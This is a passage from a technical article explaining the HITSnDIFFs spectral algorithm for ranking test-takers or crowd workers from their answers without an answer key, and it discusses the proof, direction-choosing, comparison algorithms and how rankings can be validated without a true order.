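| Theo | 0 | 2 | 5 | 11 |

Here is what happens if Iris starts with a score of 1 and the others with 0:

| Rounds of averaging | Yara | Zane | Iris | Theo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
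| 3 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.2474 | 0.2491 | 0.2509 | 0.2526 |

The scores settle into the right order after two rounds, but repeated averaging eventually brings everyone's score to 0.25. HITSnDIFFs has to recover the order before the differences between scores disappear.

### Why the second eigenvector gives the order

An eigenvector of U is a set of scores whose proportions stay the same in a round of averaging. The round only multiplies all of them by one number, the eigenvalue. This matrix has four:

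| Eigenvalue | Yara | Zane | Iris | Theo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| 2/9 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1/9 | 1 | −3 | 3 | −1 |

Any starting scores are a mixture of these four eigenvectors. Each round leaves the first unchanged and shrinks the others, the second most slowly. The first can't rank people because it gives everyone the same score in every data set, since each row of U adds up to 1. The second is the strongest one that distinguishes between people, and it puts the four people in the order of their answers. After ten rounds, the scores in the averaging table differ from 0.25 in the proportions −3, −1, 1 and 3.

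The second eigenvector also gives each option a weight, which is the average score of the people who chose it. The weights are 1 for 1A and −3 for 1B, 2 for 2A and −2 for 2B, and 3 for 3A and −1 for 3B. They work much like the slopes in Bock's nominal model, where people also rank by the total for the options they chose, but finding these weights doesn't involve a likelihood. If Yara is at the top, the option with the largest weight on each item gives the key AAA.

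Ecologists use the same alternation, which they call reciprocal averaging, to arrange sites and plant species along a gradient such as soil moisture. So the method finds the main dimension along which answers vary, but the calculation doesn't guarantee that this dimension is a single ability.

### Working with differences

To remove the useless first pattern, HITSnDIFFs keeps track of the differences between neighbours' scores instead of the scores themselves. Adding the same number to everyone's score leaves the differences unchanged, so the constant pattern disappears. The algorithm works as follows:

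1. List the respondents in any order and start with random differences between neighbours in the list.
2. Give the first person a score of 0 and add up the differences to get everyone else's.
3. Set each option's weight to the average score of its choosers.
4. Set each person's score to the average weight of their chosen options.
5. Subtract neighbouring scores to get new differences, and rescale these so that their squares add up to 1.
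6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the differences barely change, then compute the scores once more and sort people by them.

The rescaling in step 5 stops the differences from fading to zero. In the example, each round shrinks the pattern we want to 2/3 of its size and the unwanted patterns to 2/9 or less, so a few rounds are enough. The initial order of the list doesn't matter. If it is Iris, Yara, Theo, Zane, the differences settle in the proportions 4, −6 and 4. The scores are then 0, 4, −2 and 2, which give the order Yara, Zane, Iris, Theo.

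Subtracting the average score after each round would remove the constant pattern just as well. A more general technique, deflation, first computes the leading eigenvector and then removes it from the matrix. With more than 1,000 respondents, HITSnDIFFs was about 20% faster than deflation in Chen and colleagues' timings.

### Why the order is right when answers are error-free

Chen and colleagues prove that sorting by the second eigenvector produces the order that gives the table the consecutive ones property, provided that only one order does so (not counting its reverse) and everyone answered the same number of items. The proof adapts one that Atkins, Boman and Hendrickson gave for a similar algorithm in *A Spectral Algorithm for Seriation and the Consecutive Ones Problem* (1998). It has four steps, and each can be checked on the example.

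When the people are listed in the correct order, those who chose any given option form an unbroken run. So if Iris stands between Yara and Theo, she chose every option that Yara and Theo share, and Yara's new score depends on Iris at least as much as on Theo. In general, the entries of U never increase as we move away from the diagonal. Yara's row, for example, is 11, 5, 2, 0.

The next step is to find the matrix that turns one round's differences into the next round's. In the example, its rows are (6, 4, 2), (3, 6, 3) and (2, 4, 6), in eighteenths. Each entry corresponds to a pair of neighbours and a point in the list. It is the total weight that the later neighbour's new score gives to everyone beyond that point, minus the same total for the earlier neighbour. The later neighbour is closer to the people at the far end and the earlier one to the people at the near end, so the first step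 implies that no entry is negative.

The proof then uses the Perron–Frobenius theorem, which guarantees that a matrix without negative entries has an eigenvector without negative entries for its largest eigenvalue. In the example, this eigenvector is (1, 1, 1), with eigenvalue 12/18 = 2/3.

The eigenvalues of the difference matrix are those of U without the 1, so its largest eigenvalue is the second largest of U. The differences between consecutive entries of U's second eigenvector therefore all have the same sign, and the scores only rise or only fall along the list. Listing the people in another order doesn't change anyone's score, so sorting by score recovers the correct order.

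Each condition matters:

- **The order has to be unique.** Suppose three people all choose A on item 1 and three different options on item 2. They can stand in any order without breaking a run. The second eigenvalue, 1/2, then belongs to two independent patterns, and the order that the algorithm returns depends on its random start. People with identical answers simply tie. With n items of k options, error-free answers can separate at most n(k − 1) + 1 groups of people, or 201 groups for 100 items with three options.
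- **Shared options have to connect everyone.** If half the class answers AAA and the other half BBB, the eigenvalue 1 occurs twice and the halves can't be compared. This is stricter than the requirement of common items for IRT, because here both halves answered the same items.
- **Everyone has to answer equally many items.** The proof can get around this by giving people with missing answers extra options that nobody else chose, which never breaks a run. Chen and colleagues leave the extra options out when they analyse real data, because they might change the ranking.

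A single skipped answer can also break a run. If Zane skips item 1, only Yara and Iris choose 1A, and no order of the four people keeps every option's choosers together. The scores become roughly 3, 0.7, −0.8 and −2.7, so the order stays the same here, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

### Which end is the top?

Reversing the rows of the table leaves every run of ones unbroken, so the answers alone don't determine whether Yara or Theo is best. In the averaging table, Theo ranked first because Iris had the initial score of 1. If Zane had started with the 1 instead, Yara would have ranked first. Choosing the wrong direction reverses the ranking, which turns a rank correlation of 0.9 into −0.9.

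Chen and colleagues settle the direction with a rule of thumb, which assumes that weak people's guesses scatter more than able people's answers. It measures scatter by entropy, which for one item is

−(sum of p × ln p over the options)

where p is the share of a group that chose an option. Entropy is 0 if everyone in the group chose the same option and ln k, its highest value, if they divided evenly among k options. The rule computes the average entropy over all items for the top tenth of the ranking and for the bottom tenth, and takes the end with the lower average to be the able one. If nine people in a group of ten choose one option and the tenth chooses another, the entropy is 0.33. If ten people split 3, 3, 2 and 2, it is 1.37.

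The rule depends on weak people guessing. The table shows the entropy of answers to the four-option question from the discussion of Bock's model, with slopes from 1.5 to −1.5, at the lowest and highest ability in each of two classes. In the last column, people who know nothing guess at random, as in Samejima's multiple-choice model.

| Class | Abilities at the two ends | Entropy at the top | Entropy at the bottom, no guessing | Entropy at the bottom, with guessing |
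|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 2 and −2 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 1.37 |
| Weaker | 1 and −3 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 1.39 |

In the stronger class, the rule picks the correct end with or without guessing. In the weaker class without guessing, it picks the wrong end, because the best students are still divided between A and B while 81% of the worst choose D. Chen and colleagues found this failure in their own simulations, where HITSnDIFFs roughly reversed the true ranking on very hard questions with answers generated from the graded response model or Bock's model. They consider this setting arguably unrealistic because real test-takers guess. But weak test-takers can also share misconceptions, as many students did on the physics test that Smith and colleagues studied. On a test full of questions that invite misconceptions, the weakest tenth could give nearly the same answers.

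Copying can also make the rule fail. If ten students in a class of 100 copy all their answers from one weak student, their shared mistakes may form a stronger pattern than the differences in ability, which would put the ten together at one end of the ranking. Their entropy would be 0 because their answers are identical, so the rule would rank them first.

With fewer than 20 respondents, a tenth is a single person, whose entropy is always 0, so the rule needs larger groups. In the four-person example, no rule based on the answers alone could work. If we swap the letters A and B and read the items from last to first, Yara's answers become Theo's and Zane's become Iris's, so the table is the same when the ranking is reversed. Knowing the correct answer to item 2 would tell us which end of the ranking is the top, just as known answers do for the logistic models.

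### Comparison with two older algorithms

Finding an order with consecutive ones is an older problem than ranking people. Archaeologists meet it when they try to date finds by their similarities, and biologists when they put fragments of DNA in sequence. (An archaeologist has the same difficulty with direction, because similarities alone don't show which end of the sequence is older.)

Kellogg Booth and George Lueker published an algorithm in 1976 that finds every valid order and stores them all in a compact tree. Its running time is proportional to the number of answers, so no algorithm can be faster by more than a constant factor. But it returns nothing when no valid order exists. If Iris answers ABA instead of ABB, Yara has to stand next to Zane because of 2A and next to Iris because of 3A, and Theo has to stand next to Iris because of 2B and next to Zane because of 3B. These requirements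 put the four people in a circle, so no line can satisfy them all. HITSnDIFFs still gives scores of about 3.4 to Yara, 1 to Zane and Iris, and −5.4 to Theo, which is the order a teacher with the key AAA would get by counting correct answers.

Atkins and colleagues also use an eigenvector. They count how many options each pair of people share, and look for scores that make the sum of

(number of shared options) × (difference in scores)²

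over all pairs as small as possible, while keeping the scores centred on 0 and their spread fixed. People who often agree therefore get similar scores. When scores tie, the algorithm runs again on the tied group, so it can find every valid order, as Booth and Lueker's does. HITSnDIFFs promises only the single order when there is just one. Unlike Booth and Lueker's algorithm, this one still returns an order when the answers contain errors.

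In the error-free case, the two eigenvector methods differ only in how they count agreement. Atkins and colleagues count every shared option equally, whereas HITSnDIFFs divides each option's contribution by the number of people who chose it, so rare options count for more. In the example, the Atkins method gives scores of 3, 0.7, −0.7 and −3, which puts Zane and Iris closer together than the other two neighboring pairs. HITSnDIFFs makes all three gaps equal.

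Chen and colleagues think the older method handles noise less well because the differences between neighboring people's scores are more uneven. A person's score is the sum of the differences before them in the list, and errors in the answers can give some differences the wrong sign. If all the differences are small, one wrong sign moves people only slightly, but one large difference with the wrong sign can move everyone after it past many others. In their simulations, the older method did produce more uneven differences and less stable rankings. Experiments support this explanation, but no theorem yet covers how HITSnDIFFs behaves with noisy answers.

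| Algorithm | Error-free answers | Answers with errors | Running time for m people, n items and t rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booth–Lueker | every valid order | no order | proportional to mn |
| Atkins–Boman–Hendrickson | every valid order | an order, no guarantee | m²n with the standard software, mnt if done carefully |
| HITSnDIFFs | the valid order, if there is only one | an order, no guarantee | mnt |

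(The times for the two eigenvector methods are for a single order, without repeating the calculation on tied groups.)

HITSnDIFFs is fast because it never computes the update matrix. For 10,000 people and 100 items, that matrix would have 100 million entries and take about 10 billion multiplications to build. Instead, each round averages over the million answers, which takes a few million steps. In Chen and colleagues' timings, fitting a graded response model to the same data took orders of magnitude longer.

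Chen and colleagues also report that the running time of the Atkins method unavoidably grows with the square of the number of people. But in the 2019 master's thesis that introduced HITSnDIFFs, their coauthor Subhodeep Mitra concluded that a round of either method takes about mn steps, and the measured times of both grew in proportion to the number of people. The arithmetic supports Mitra's conclusion, since a round of the Atkins method needs only two passes through the table of answers and one multiplication per person. The quadratic growth must therefore come from how the later programs implement the method. A careful implementation can be about as fast per round as HITSnDIFFs, so the better reason to prefer HITSnDIFFs is its stability with noisy answers.

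## Why benchmarks lack a true ranking of ability

Chen and colleagues tested HITSnDIFFs mainly on simulated answers, for which they knew the true order. They write that they know of no benchmark of real answers with a known true ranking of users by ability. They had looked at the data sets in two papers that compare methods for finding correct answers, *SQUARE* by Sheshadri and Lease (2013) and *Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing* by Zheng, Li and colleagues (2017). They count 20 data sets, but the papers list ten and five. There still seems to be no benchmark with a known true ranking in 2026, although some newer data sets come closer.

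### What public data sets record

Sheshadri and Lease accepted only data sets with correct labels, and all five of Zheng and colleagues' sets have correct labels for at least some tasks. Both papers describe workers only by comparing their answers with those labels, which gives an accuracy, a raw score written as a percentage. This accuracy is often based on few answers. One set in *SQUARE*, in which workers rated how suitable websites are for children, has 3,317 labels from 269 workers, or about 12 each.

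Education research has the same problem. *Enhancing Item Response Theory for Cognitive Diagnosis* (2019) and *Exploring Student Representation For Neural Cognitive Diagnosis* (2021) both estimate how well students have mastered each topic and state that no ground truth exists for these estimates.

Researchers who need a true order therefore create one. *An Active Learning Approach for Jointly Estimating Worker Performance and Annotation Reliability* (2014) simulates its first pool of workers because the skill of real workers is hard to determine definitively. *REALM* (2026), a method for training language models on labels of uneven quality, recovers the order of annotators whose reliability the researchers had set. On real data, the comparison is again with each worker's agreement with the correct labels.

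### Qualification tests and credentials

A qualification test seems to be an independent measure of ability, because workers take it before the real tasks. Zheng and colleagues gave one to the 85 workers who judged whether tweets about companies were positive. For their other four data sets, such tests were either not public or never given.

The qualification test had 20 questions of the same kind as the main task. At the workers' average accuracy of 79%, a score from 20 questions has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, compared with 2.7 points for the roughly 235 answers each worker gave in the main task. Using the qualification test to validate results from the main task would therefore mean checking a longer test against a shorter, less precise one. Workers can also take the qualification test carefully and then rush through the paid work.

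Most qualification tests serve to exclude people, and researchers report who passed:

- In *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, annotators sat a ten-item test in their subject, and 24 of the 33 crowd workers passed. With a pass mark of eight, someone who would get 70% of such items right in the long run passes 38% of the time, and someone who would get 85% right fails 18% of the time.
- For *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), candidates rated 20 samples, and their ratings had to correlate with those of experts at 0.65 or more on each of four dimensions. Of 787 candidates, 167 passed. A correlation from 20 samples is imprecise, though. A person whose long-run correlation is exactly 0.65 could easily get anything from about 0.3 to 0.85.

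These tests give each candidate a score, so they could be used to rank candidates, but the ranking would be poor, especially among those who passed, because the pass mark removes most of the differences between them.

Credentials sort people into groups. *VisJudge-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for judging charts, compares annotators who work with data or visualisation with those who don't. The professionals agreed with one another slightly more, with an average within-group error of 0.42, against 0.49 for the others. Agreement needn't reflect ability, and even if it did, a gap this small would be weak evidence about how any particular professional compares with any particular amateur.

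Papers do often report some of their annotators' credentials. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from natural language processing papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers reported annotators' expertise for 86.5% of the tasks, language proficiency for 24.0% and training for 18.7%. Rates across the field are probably lower, because the search favoured papers that emphasise annotation. A label such as "expert" or "crowd worker" also can't rank the people who share it.

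Dopanim, the set of photographs of similar-looking animals, comes closest to being an exception. In *dopanim*, Herde, Huseljic and colleagues (2024) describe recruiting 20 student assistants and giving some of them extra tutorials on particular groups of animals, so that their expertise would differ. The students also assessed themselves and answered technical questions about wildlife. None of the seven other data sets in the paper's comparison has such information about its annotators.

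The tutorials show who had more instruction on which animals, but a student with no extra tutorial may have been watching birds since childhood. Self-assessments depend on modesty as well as skill, and the wildlife questions are one more short test. All three should correlate with ability, so a ranking unrelated to all three would be suspect, but they don't give the true order of the 20 students.

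### How noisy the raw score is

When the correct labels are known, the obvious substitute for a true ranking is to order the annotators by accuracy. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018), a survey, describes questions with known answers as one of the most objective ways to measure workers' performance. But accuracy on a limited number of questions still depends partly on chance. A score of 60% on 25 items has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/25), or about 10 percentage points. If two people would get 70% and 60% right in the long run, the better one scores higher on 25 items about 72% of the time, ties 9% of the time and scores lower 19% of the time.

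The table shows the results of this calculation for the six data sets of Wullschleger and colleagues. The last two columns are calculated on the assumption that every annotator gave the average number of labels and that true accuracies follow a normal distribution.

| Data set | Labels per annotator | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between annotators | Standard error for one annotator | Pairs of annotators in the wrong order |
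|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dopanim | 2,603 | 66% | 14.6 points | 0.9 points | 2% |
| SentimentPolarity | 137 | 77% | 17.2 points | 3.6 points | 7% |
| MusicGenres | 67 | 73% | 24.4 points | 5.4 points | 7% |
| CIFAR10H | 200 | 95% | 5.7 points | 1.6 points | 9% |
| CIFAR10N | 201 | 82% | 6.2 points | 2.7 points | 15% |
| RTE | 34 | 84% | 12.4 points | 6.3 points | 17% |

On CIFAR10H everyone gave 200 labels, and on Dopanim all 20 annotators gave many. On the other four data sets, a few people gave many of the labels and most gave far fewer than the average, so the rankings computed from those data are probably less reliable.

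Errors of this size matter when researchers use the raw score to judge other methods. Chen and colleagues used it this way on six real tests with 20 to 36 questions, although they called it "far from the perfect gold standard". In their simulations, HITSnDIFFs sometimes came closer to the true order than the raw score did, even though the raw score used the correct answers. On a well-targeted 20-item test in a standard normal population, raw scores correlate at about 0.91 with true ability. A method that recovered the abilities perfectly would therefore correlate at only about 0.91 with the raw scores, and a worse method that repeated the raw scores' errors could correlate more strongly.

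### Which items count

Collecting more answers shrinks the standard error, but the items themselves also affect the order. In one data set of Zheng and colleagues, workers judged whether two product descriptions refer to the same product. The correct answer is "different" for 7,034 pairs and "same" for 1,101. A worker who answered "different" every time without reading anything would be right 86% of the time, while the average worker was right 79%. Ranking by accuracy would put that worker above the average one, and adding more pairs from the same catalogue would not change this. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* cites research that found highly skewed answers to be the biggest threat to tests with known answers.

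Zheng and colleagues use a different measure for this data set, one that rewards finding the matching pairs. This suits a shop that wants to remove duplicates from its catalogue. A shop that mainly worries about merging two different products would choose another measure and get a different order of workers. Each order is correct for its purpose, and we can't use the answer key to choose between the purposes.

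### Ability without a model

A true ranking would have to order people by the same quantity that the method estimates, and that quantity depends on a model. *Efficient Online Crowdsourcing with Complex Annotations* (2024) defines a worker's competence as the expected similarity between the worker's answers and the true ones, which it says is well defined only with a specific noise model, a distribution that connects the truth with the worker's answers. Likewise, θ in IRT has a meaning only through the curves that turn it into probabilities. Ana and Ben tied under the 1PL, but Ana ranked higher under the 3PL. Ivo had a higher raw score than Hana but ranked below her under the 2PL. More answers from many people can show which model fits better, but nobody can look up θ to check which ranking is correct.

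A true order can exist even though no data set contains it. If the isotonic assumption holds, so that abler people do at least as well on every item, the true order is the same under any model whose curves rise with ability.

### Grades and job performance

An external criterion, such as school grades or job performance, avoids the test's errors because it is collected separately, but it also measures something different. Grades usually reflect homework and attendance as well as knowledge, and employers can observe job performance only for the people they hired.

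Judging methods by how well their estimates correlate with grades can favour the worse method. Suppose grades correlate at 0.7 with the ability we want to measure and at 0.4 with diligence, and that diligence is unrelated to the ability. Method A's estimates correlate at 0.95 with the ability. Method B's correlate at 0.90 with the ability and at 0.2 with diligence, because diligent people make fewer careless mistakes on its items. If the remaining errors in the estimates are unrelated to grades, A's estimates correlate with grades at 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.67 and B's at 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.71.

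Even without the effect of diligence, grades would hardly separate the two methods. Their correlations with grades would be 0.67 and 0.63, and it would take about 500 students for that gap to reach twice its standard error. A criterion like this can help detect a ranking that is badly wrong or reversed, but it is much too insensitive for choosing between two decent methods.

### Why labels are easier to check

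Researchers who infer correct answers face this problem to a lesser degree because they can inspect the items. For example, the photographs in Dopanim come from iNaturalist, a website where people record plants and animals, and several of its users had confirmed the species in each one. A biologist who doubts a label can look at the photograph again.

Answer keys can still be unreliable. Sheshadri and Lease warn that errors in these keys could affect comparisons between methods. In another collection of website ratings, which Zheng and colleagues used, ten methods each matched the supplied ratings on only 35% to 37% of websites, although the average worker matched them 65% of the time. On the similar set in *SQUARE*, a simple majority vote was right 88% of the time. The websites with a supplied rating may have been unusually hard, or many of the ratings may be wrong, and someone could have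 found out which by checking the websites.

If two methods disagree about which of two workers is more able, we can only ask the workers more questions, and then we have to choose the items again. Some labels are similarly hard to check. In one task of Zheng and colleagues, workers rate the strength of an emotion in a text from −100 to 100, and no expert can look up the true number. But most crowdsourcing tasks have answers that a person can verify.

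### When a very long test is as good as a true ranking

A sceptic could reply that this overstates a practical difficulty. If everyone answered thousands of items with a reliable answer key, ranking people by percentage correct would effectively give a true ranking.

Stout showed that if a test's items measure a single ability, and the chance of answering each item correctly rises with that ability, the order of the raw scores approaches the order of the abilities as the test gets longer.

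If people have different strengths, a long test still determines an order, but only for its particular mix of items. That order may be all we need. An employer who wants people to label photographs of these 15 kinds of animal, in these proportions, can rank the Dopanim students by accuracy and expect to get about 186 of the 190 pairs right, assuming no student received systematically harder photographs. A true ranking may add nothing for that job. The order may not hold for photographs of mushrooms, or even for a different mix of the same animals.

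The argument also assumes that people don't change during the test. For someone who answers 60% of items correctly, estimating accuracy with a standard error of one percentage point takes 2,400 items, or 40 hours at one minute per item. People learn and get tired in that time. The large data set in *A Dataset for the Validation of Truth Inference Algorithms Suitable for Online Deployment* (2024) has about six million annotations from about two thousand workers, or 3,000 each on average. These annotations cover several types of task over about six months, so a single accuracy for each worker would average over changes in both the worker's performance and the type of task.

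Errors in the answer key don't average out either. Suppose the key is wrong on 5% of items. One person gets 92% of the correctly keyed items right and matches the faulty key on 20% of the others. A second person gets only 90% of the correctly keyed items right but shares the misconception behind the faulty answers, and matches them 60% of the time. Their long-run scores are 88.4% and 88.5%, so the weaker person ranks higher even on a very long test.

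Language models meet these conditions better than people do. They can all answer the same 14,042 MMLU questions without getting tired, and if those questions were a random sample from a larger pool, the standard error of a score of 70% would be 0.4 points. We can therefore rank the models on MMLU almost exactly. But MMLU weights each of its 57 subjects by its number of questions, and a different weighting could change the order.

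## Checking a ranking without a true one

Researchers can check an estimated ranking in several ways without a true one, though each check catches some faults and misses others. The experiments on HITSnDIFFs, which ranks people using only their shared answers, use three of these checks and run into the main pitfalls.

### Respondents with planted abilities

The most common check is to simulate respondents with known abilities and see how closely the method recovers the order of those abilities. Chen and colleagues generated answers from Samejima's graded response model, Bock's nominal model and Samejima's multiple-choice model, the only one of the three that accounts for guessing. By default, 100 simulated people answered 100 questions with three options each.

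Abilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1 and discriminations from 0 to 10. A discrimination of 10 is less extreme than it looks, because these abilities have a standard deviation of only 0.29. On the usual scale, where abilities have a standard deviation of 1, it equals 2.9. For the graded response model, the researchers halved the range of discriminations, so the average was about 0.7 on the usual scale, which is ordinary for a school test.

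HITSnDIFFs competed with the older eigenvector method of Atkins and colleagues, with HITS, and with three relatives of HITS called TruthFinder, Investment and PooledInvestment. Two further baselines received information that is normally missing, and Chen and colleagues call them "cheating competitors":

- True-answer has the answer key and ranks people by raw score.
- GRM-estimator knows the order of each question's options from best to worst and fits a graded response model.

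When the number of questions varied, HITSnDIFFs matched or beat every other method, including the two informed baselines, at recovering the planted order on answers from all three models. The informed baselines beat it when there were few respondents. HITSnDIFFs also did well when people skipped questions at random.

Its accuracy dropped when discriminations ran only from 0 to 2.5, but this was because the test provided too little information about ability. Under the graded response model, 100 such questions provide about 1.1 units of information in total, so even estimates made with the true item parameters would have a correlation of only about 0.7 with the simulated abilities. A correlation from a simulation is hard to interpret without knowing the highest value that the data allow.

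### What the simulating model builds in

Surprisingly, HITSnDIFFs can beat a count of correct answers even though it does not use the answer key. This is probably because in all three models the wrong options attract people of different ability, so a wrong answer contains evidence that HITSnDIFFs uses and the raw score discards. Wrong answers on real tests may be less useful. On the physics test that Smith and colleagues studied, the order of the wrong options changed from one group of students to another.

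Simulating answers from a model favours methods that share its assumptions. GRM-estimator is in theory the best method for answers from the graded response model, yet it did poorly on answers from Samejima's multiple-choice model because it makes no allowance for guessing. HITSnDIFFs did well on answers from all three models tested, which is stronger evidence than doing well on one. But all three models assume a single ability and independent answers, and none includes copying or questions that mislead the best students.

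In the error-free simulation, only HITSnDIFFs and the method of Atkins and colleagues recovered the planted order. This result depends on a choice by Chen and colleagues, who placed 90% of the people in the upper half of the ability range. They did so because with an even spread, the table of answers would look the same from both ends, and no method could tell which end is the top.

The uneven spread also makes the entropy rule choose correctly, because the top tenth of the people spans about 0.06 in ability and gives nearly identical answers, while the bottom tenth is scattered over half the range. If 90% of the people had been weak instead, the answers would have been the mirror image, and the same rule would have ranked the weakest person first.

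### When the ranking came out backwards

When Chen and colleagues made the questions harder, the entropy rule produced nearly reversed rankings on answers from the graded response model and Bock's model. They tried seven ranges of difficulty, the hardest from 0.5 to 1.5, and kept abilities between 0 and 1.

A typical question in the hardest range has a discrimination of 2.5 and thresholds of 0.83 and 1.17. The weakest person, at θ = 0, chooses the worst option 89% of the time. The strongest, at θ = 1, chooses the worst option 40% of the time, the middle one 21% and the best one 40%. The entropy of the answers is 0.43 for the weakest person and 1.06 for the strongest, so the rule picks the wrong end. Only about 18% of all answers to this question are correct, fewer than random guessing would produce.

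The reversal did not occur on answers from Samejima's multiple-choice model, which includes guessing. Chen and colleagues argue in defence that real test-takers guess. That is fair for an exam, but they also say the two models without guessing are the ones that suit crowd work, where people usually don't guess.

A backwards ranking is the worst result a method can give, and readers can easily miss it in a summary. The main charts in Chen and colleagues' paper leave out negative correlations. In the error-free test, PooledInvestment's correlations were all negative, so the researchers scored the reverse of its ranking. They did the same for the method of Atkins and colleagues on two real data sets. This was generous to the competing methods, but anyone who had used them on those data would have gotten a backwards ranking.

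### Planted annotators with errors of the wrong kind

One way to guard against the first trap is to plant errors that break the method's assumptions. *REALM* does this for a method that trains a language model on labels from several annotators and learns one number, β, for each. The method assumes an annotator gives the language model's prediction with probability β and otherwise picks one of the K options at random.

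The researchers simulated annotators who were right 90%, 50% or 10% of the time. In some runs the wrong labels were spread evenly over the other options, as the method assumes. In others they clustered on one neighbouring option, or each annotator always made the same predictable mistake. The method recovered the true order in every three-person pool with even errors, and it also recovered the ranking under the two kinds of error that violate its assumption.

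The table shows the learned β when the pool had one annotator of each kind. The values in brackets come from the method's formula, which implies that an annotator with accuracy p should get β = (p − 1/K)/(1 − 1/K), or 0 if that is negative. The last two columns give Spearman correlations for larger pools, with annotator accuracies spaced evenly from 90% to 10%.

| Data set | Options | Right 90% | Right 50% | Right 10% | 5 annotators | 10 annotators |
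|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiddleSense | 5 | 0.89 (0.88) | 0.39 (0.38) | 0.02 (0) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OpenBookQA | 4 | 0.82 (0.87) | 0.33 (0.33) | 0.02 (0) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| ARC | 4 | 0.95 (0.87) | 0.71 (0.33) | 0.21 (0) | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| PubMedQA | 3 | 0.99 (0.85) | 0.82 (0.25) | 0.00 (0) | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| PIQA | 2 | 0.30 (0.80) | 0.01 (0) | 0.00 (0) | 0.98 | 0.84 |

The paper compares β directly with the planted accuracy and concludes that the method underestimates weak annotators. On RiddleSense and OpenBookQA, the two numbers differ only because they measure different things, and the learned values are almost exactly right. The method does greatly overestimate the middle annotator on ARC and PubMedQA and underestimate the best one on PIQA. None of this changes the order of the three annotators.

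On questions with two options, a pure guesser is right half the time, and someone who is right only 10% of the time is reliably wrong. The method can't represent someone who is reliably wrong, so it should give everyone at or below chance a β of 0. That is half the annotators in the ten-person PIQA pool. If a method ordered the top five perfectly and the bottom five at random, its correlation would average 0.88, so most of the gap between 0.84 and a perfect correlation comes from this limit of the model, not bad luck.

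Ties in the planted order also lower the highest Spearman correlation that a strict order can reach. With planted accuracies of 90%, 10% and 10%, that maximum is 0.87, and *REALM* reached it.

These pools are easier to rank than most real ones. Neighbours in the ten-person pool differ by nine percentage points, while the annotators of CIFAR10N had a standard deviation of six. For the real crowd data, the researchers kept only the annotators who agreed most and least with the correct labels (150 of each for two sets of Wikipedia comments). Leaving out the annotators in between raises any rank correlation. But they included a useful control, a set of Reddit comments labelled by trained raters of similar quality, on which the method did no better than ordinary training.

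A rank correlation also ignores everything except order, so it can be perfect even when the estimates differ. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* attributes a published correlation of exactly 1 between two models' ability estimates to rounding. The unrounded value was between 0.999797 and 0.999931 in all 20 repetitions. The paper recommends reporting another measure alongside the correlation, such as the error in each person's expected share of correct answers across the whole item bank, the number of distinct estimates, or how often the intervals contain the planted value. The number of distinct estimates matters most for a ranking, because a method that gives several people the same estimate leaves ties to break.

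### Item parameters from a real test

A simulation is more realistic if its items come from a real test. Chen and colleagues used the published 3PL parameters of the American Experience test, a 40-question history test that 2,692 students had taken. They drew abilities from a standard normal distribution and simulated ten groups of 100 students, about the size of a large class, and ten groups of 2,692.

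HITSnDIFFs ranked the students better and more consistently than the other methods without an answer key, but this time the two informed baselines did better. The 3PL models only whether an answer is right or wrong, so the published parameters contain no information about which wrong options students choose. This may be why HITSnDIFFs lost its advantage over raw scores, which is the result to expect on a test whose wrong answers are uninformative.

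Having only forty questions also limits how accurate any method can be. If each question had a discrimination of 1, average difficulty and a guessing parameter of 0.2, even someone who knew all these parameters could only produce ability estimates that correlate at about 0.92 with the true abilities.

The researchers based a second simulation on an analysis of 29 language-understanding data sets in which language models answered the questions. The most discriminating questions in those data sets tend to be either easy or hard, so the question parameters form a half-moon when plotted. HITSnDIFFs also did well in this simulation, with 100 respondents and 100 questions.

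A method that passes a simulation based on a real test can handle that test's length, difficulty and quality. But the simulation's parameters come from a model fitted to real answers, so the simulated answers lack anything that model left out, such as links between questions on the same topic or the shared effect of a bad teacher on a group of students.

### Raw scores on a withheld answer key

Real answers contain all of these complications. If somebody has an answer key, the researcher can hide it from the method, rank people without it, and compare the result with their raw scores. Chen and colleagues did this on six small sets of multiple-choice answers:

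| Data set | People | Questions | Options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 50 | 24 | 5 |
| English | 63 | 30 | 5 |
| IT | 36 | 25 | 4 |
| Medicine | 45 | 36 | 4 |
| Pokémon | 55 | 20 | 6 |
| Science | 111 | 20 | 5 |

On average, PooledInvestment and HITS agreed slightly better with the raw scores than HITSnDIFFs did. No method agreed best on all six sets. HITSnDIFFs did much better than the others on two of them, and the other methods, apart from that of Atkins and colleagues, tended to get similar results. With 36 to 111 people, a correlation near 0.8 has a standard error of 0.03 to 0.06, so a slight difference in the average is weak evidence about which method is better.

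Checking a ranking against the raw score has a second problem. If both come from the same answers, luck in those answers affects both, so the check favours methods that resemble counting correct answers. HITS and PooledInvestment closely resemble counting when most people are right, because they reward people for choosing popular options.

Suppose a test has 20 questions of average difficulty, ten with a discrimination of 1.75 and ten with 0.25, and the abilities of the people taking it follow a standard normal distribution. One method weights each question by its discrimination. The other counts how often each person agrees with the majority, and the majority is wrong on one of the low-discrimination questions.

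| Method | Correlation with true ability | With the raw score on the same questions | With the raw score on 20 new questions of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted score | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Agreement with the majority | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.75 |

The worse method looks better when both rankings are compared with raw scores on the same questions. Comparing them with raw scores on new questions puts the two methods in the right order, because the luck in the new scores is unrelated to the luck in either ranking. A researcher with only one test can get the same effect by ranking people on half of the questions and using the answer key to score them on the other half. With 50 people, though, the correlation between each ranking and the raw scores has a standard error of about 0.05, which is as large as the gap between the two methods.

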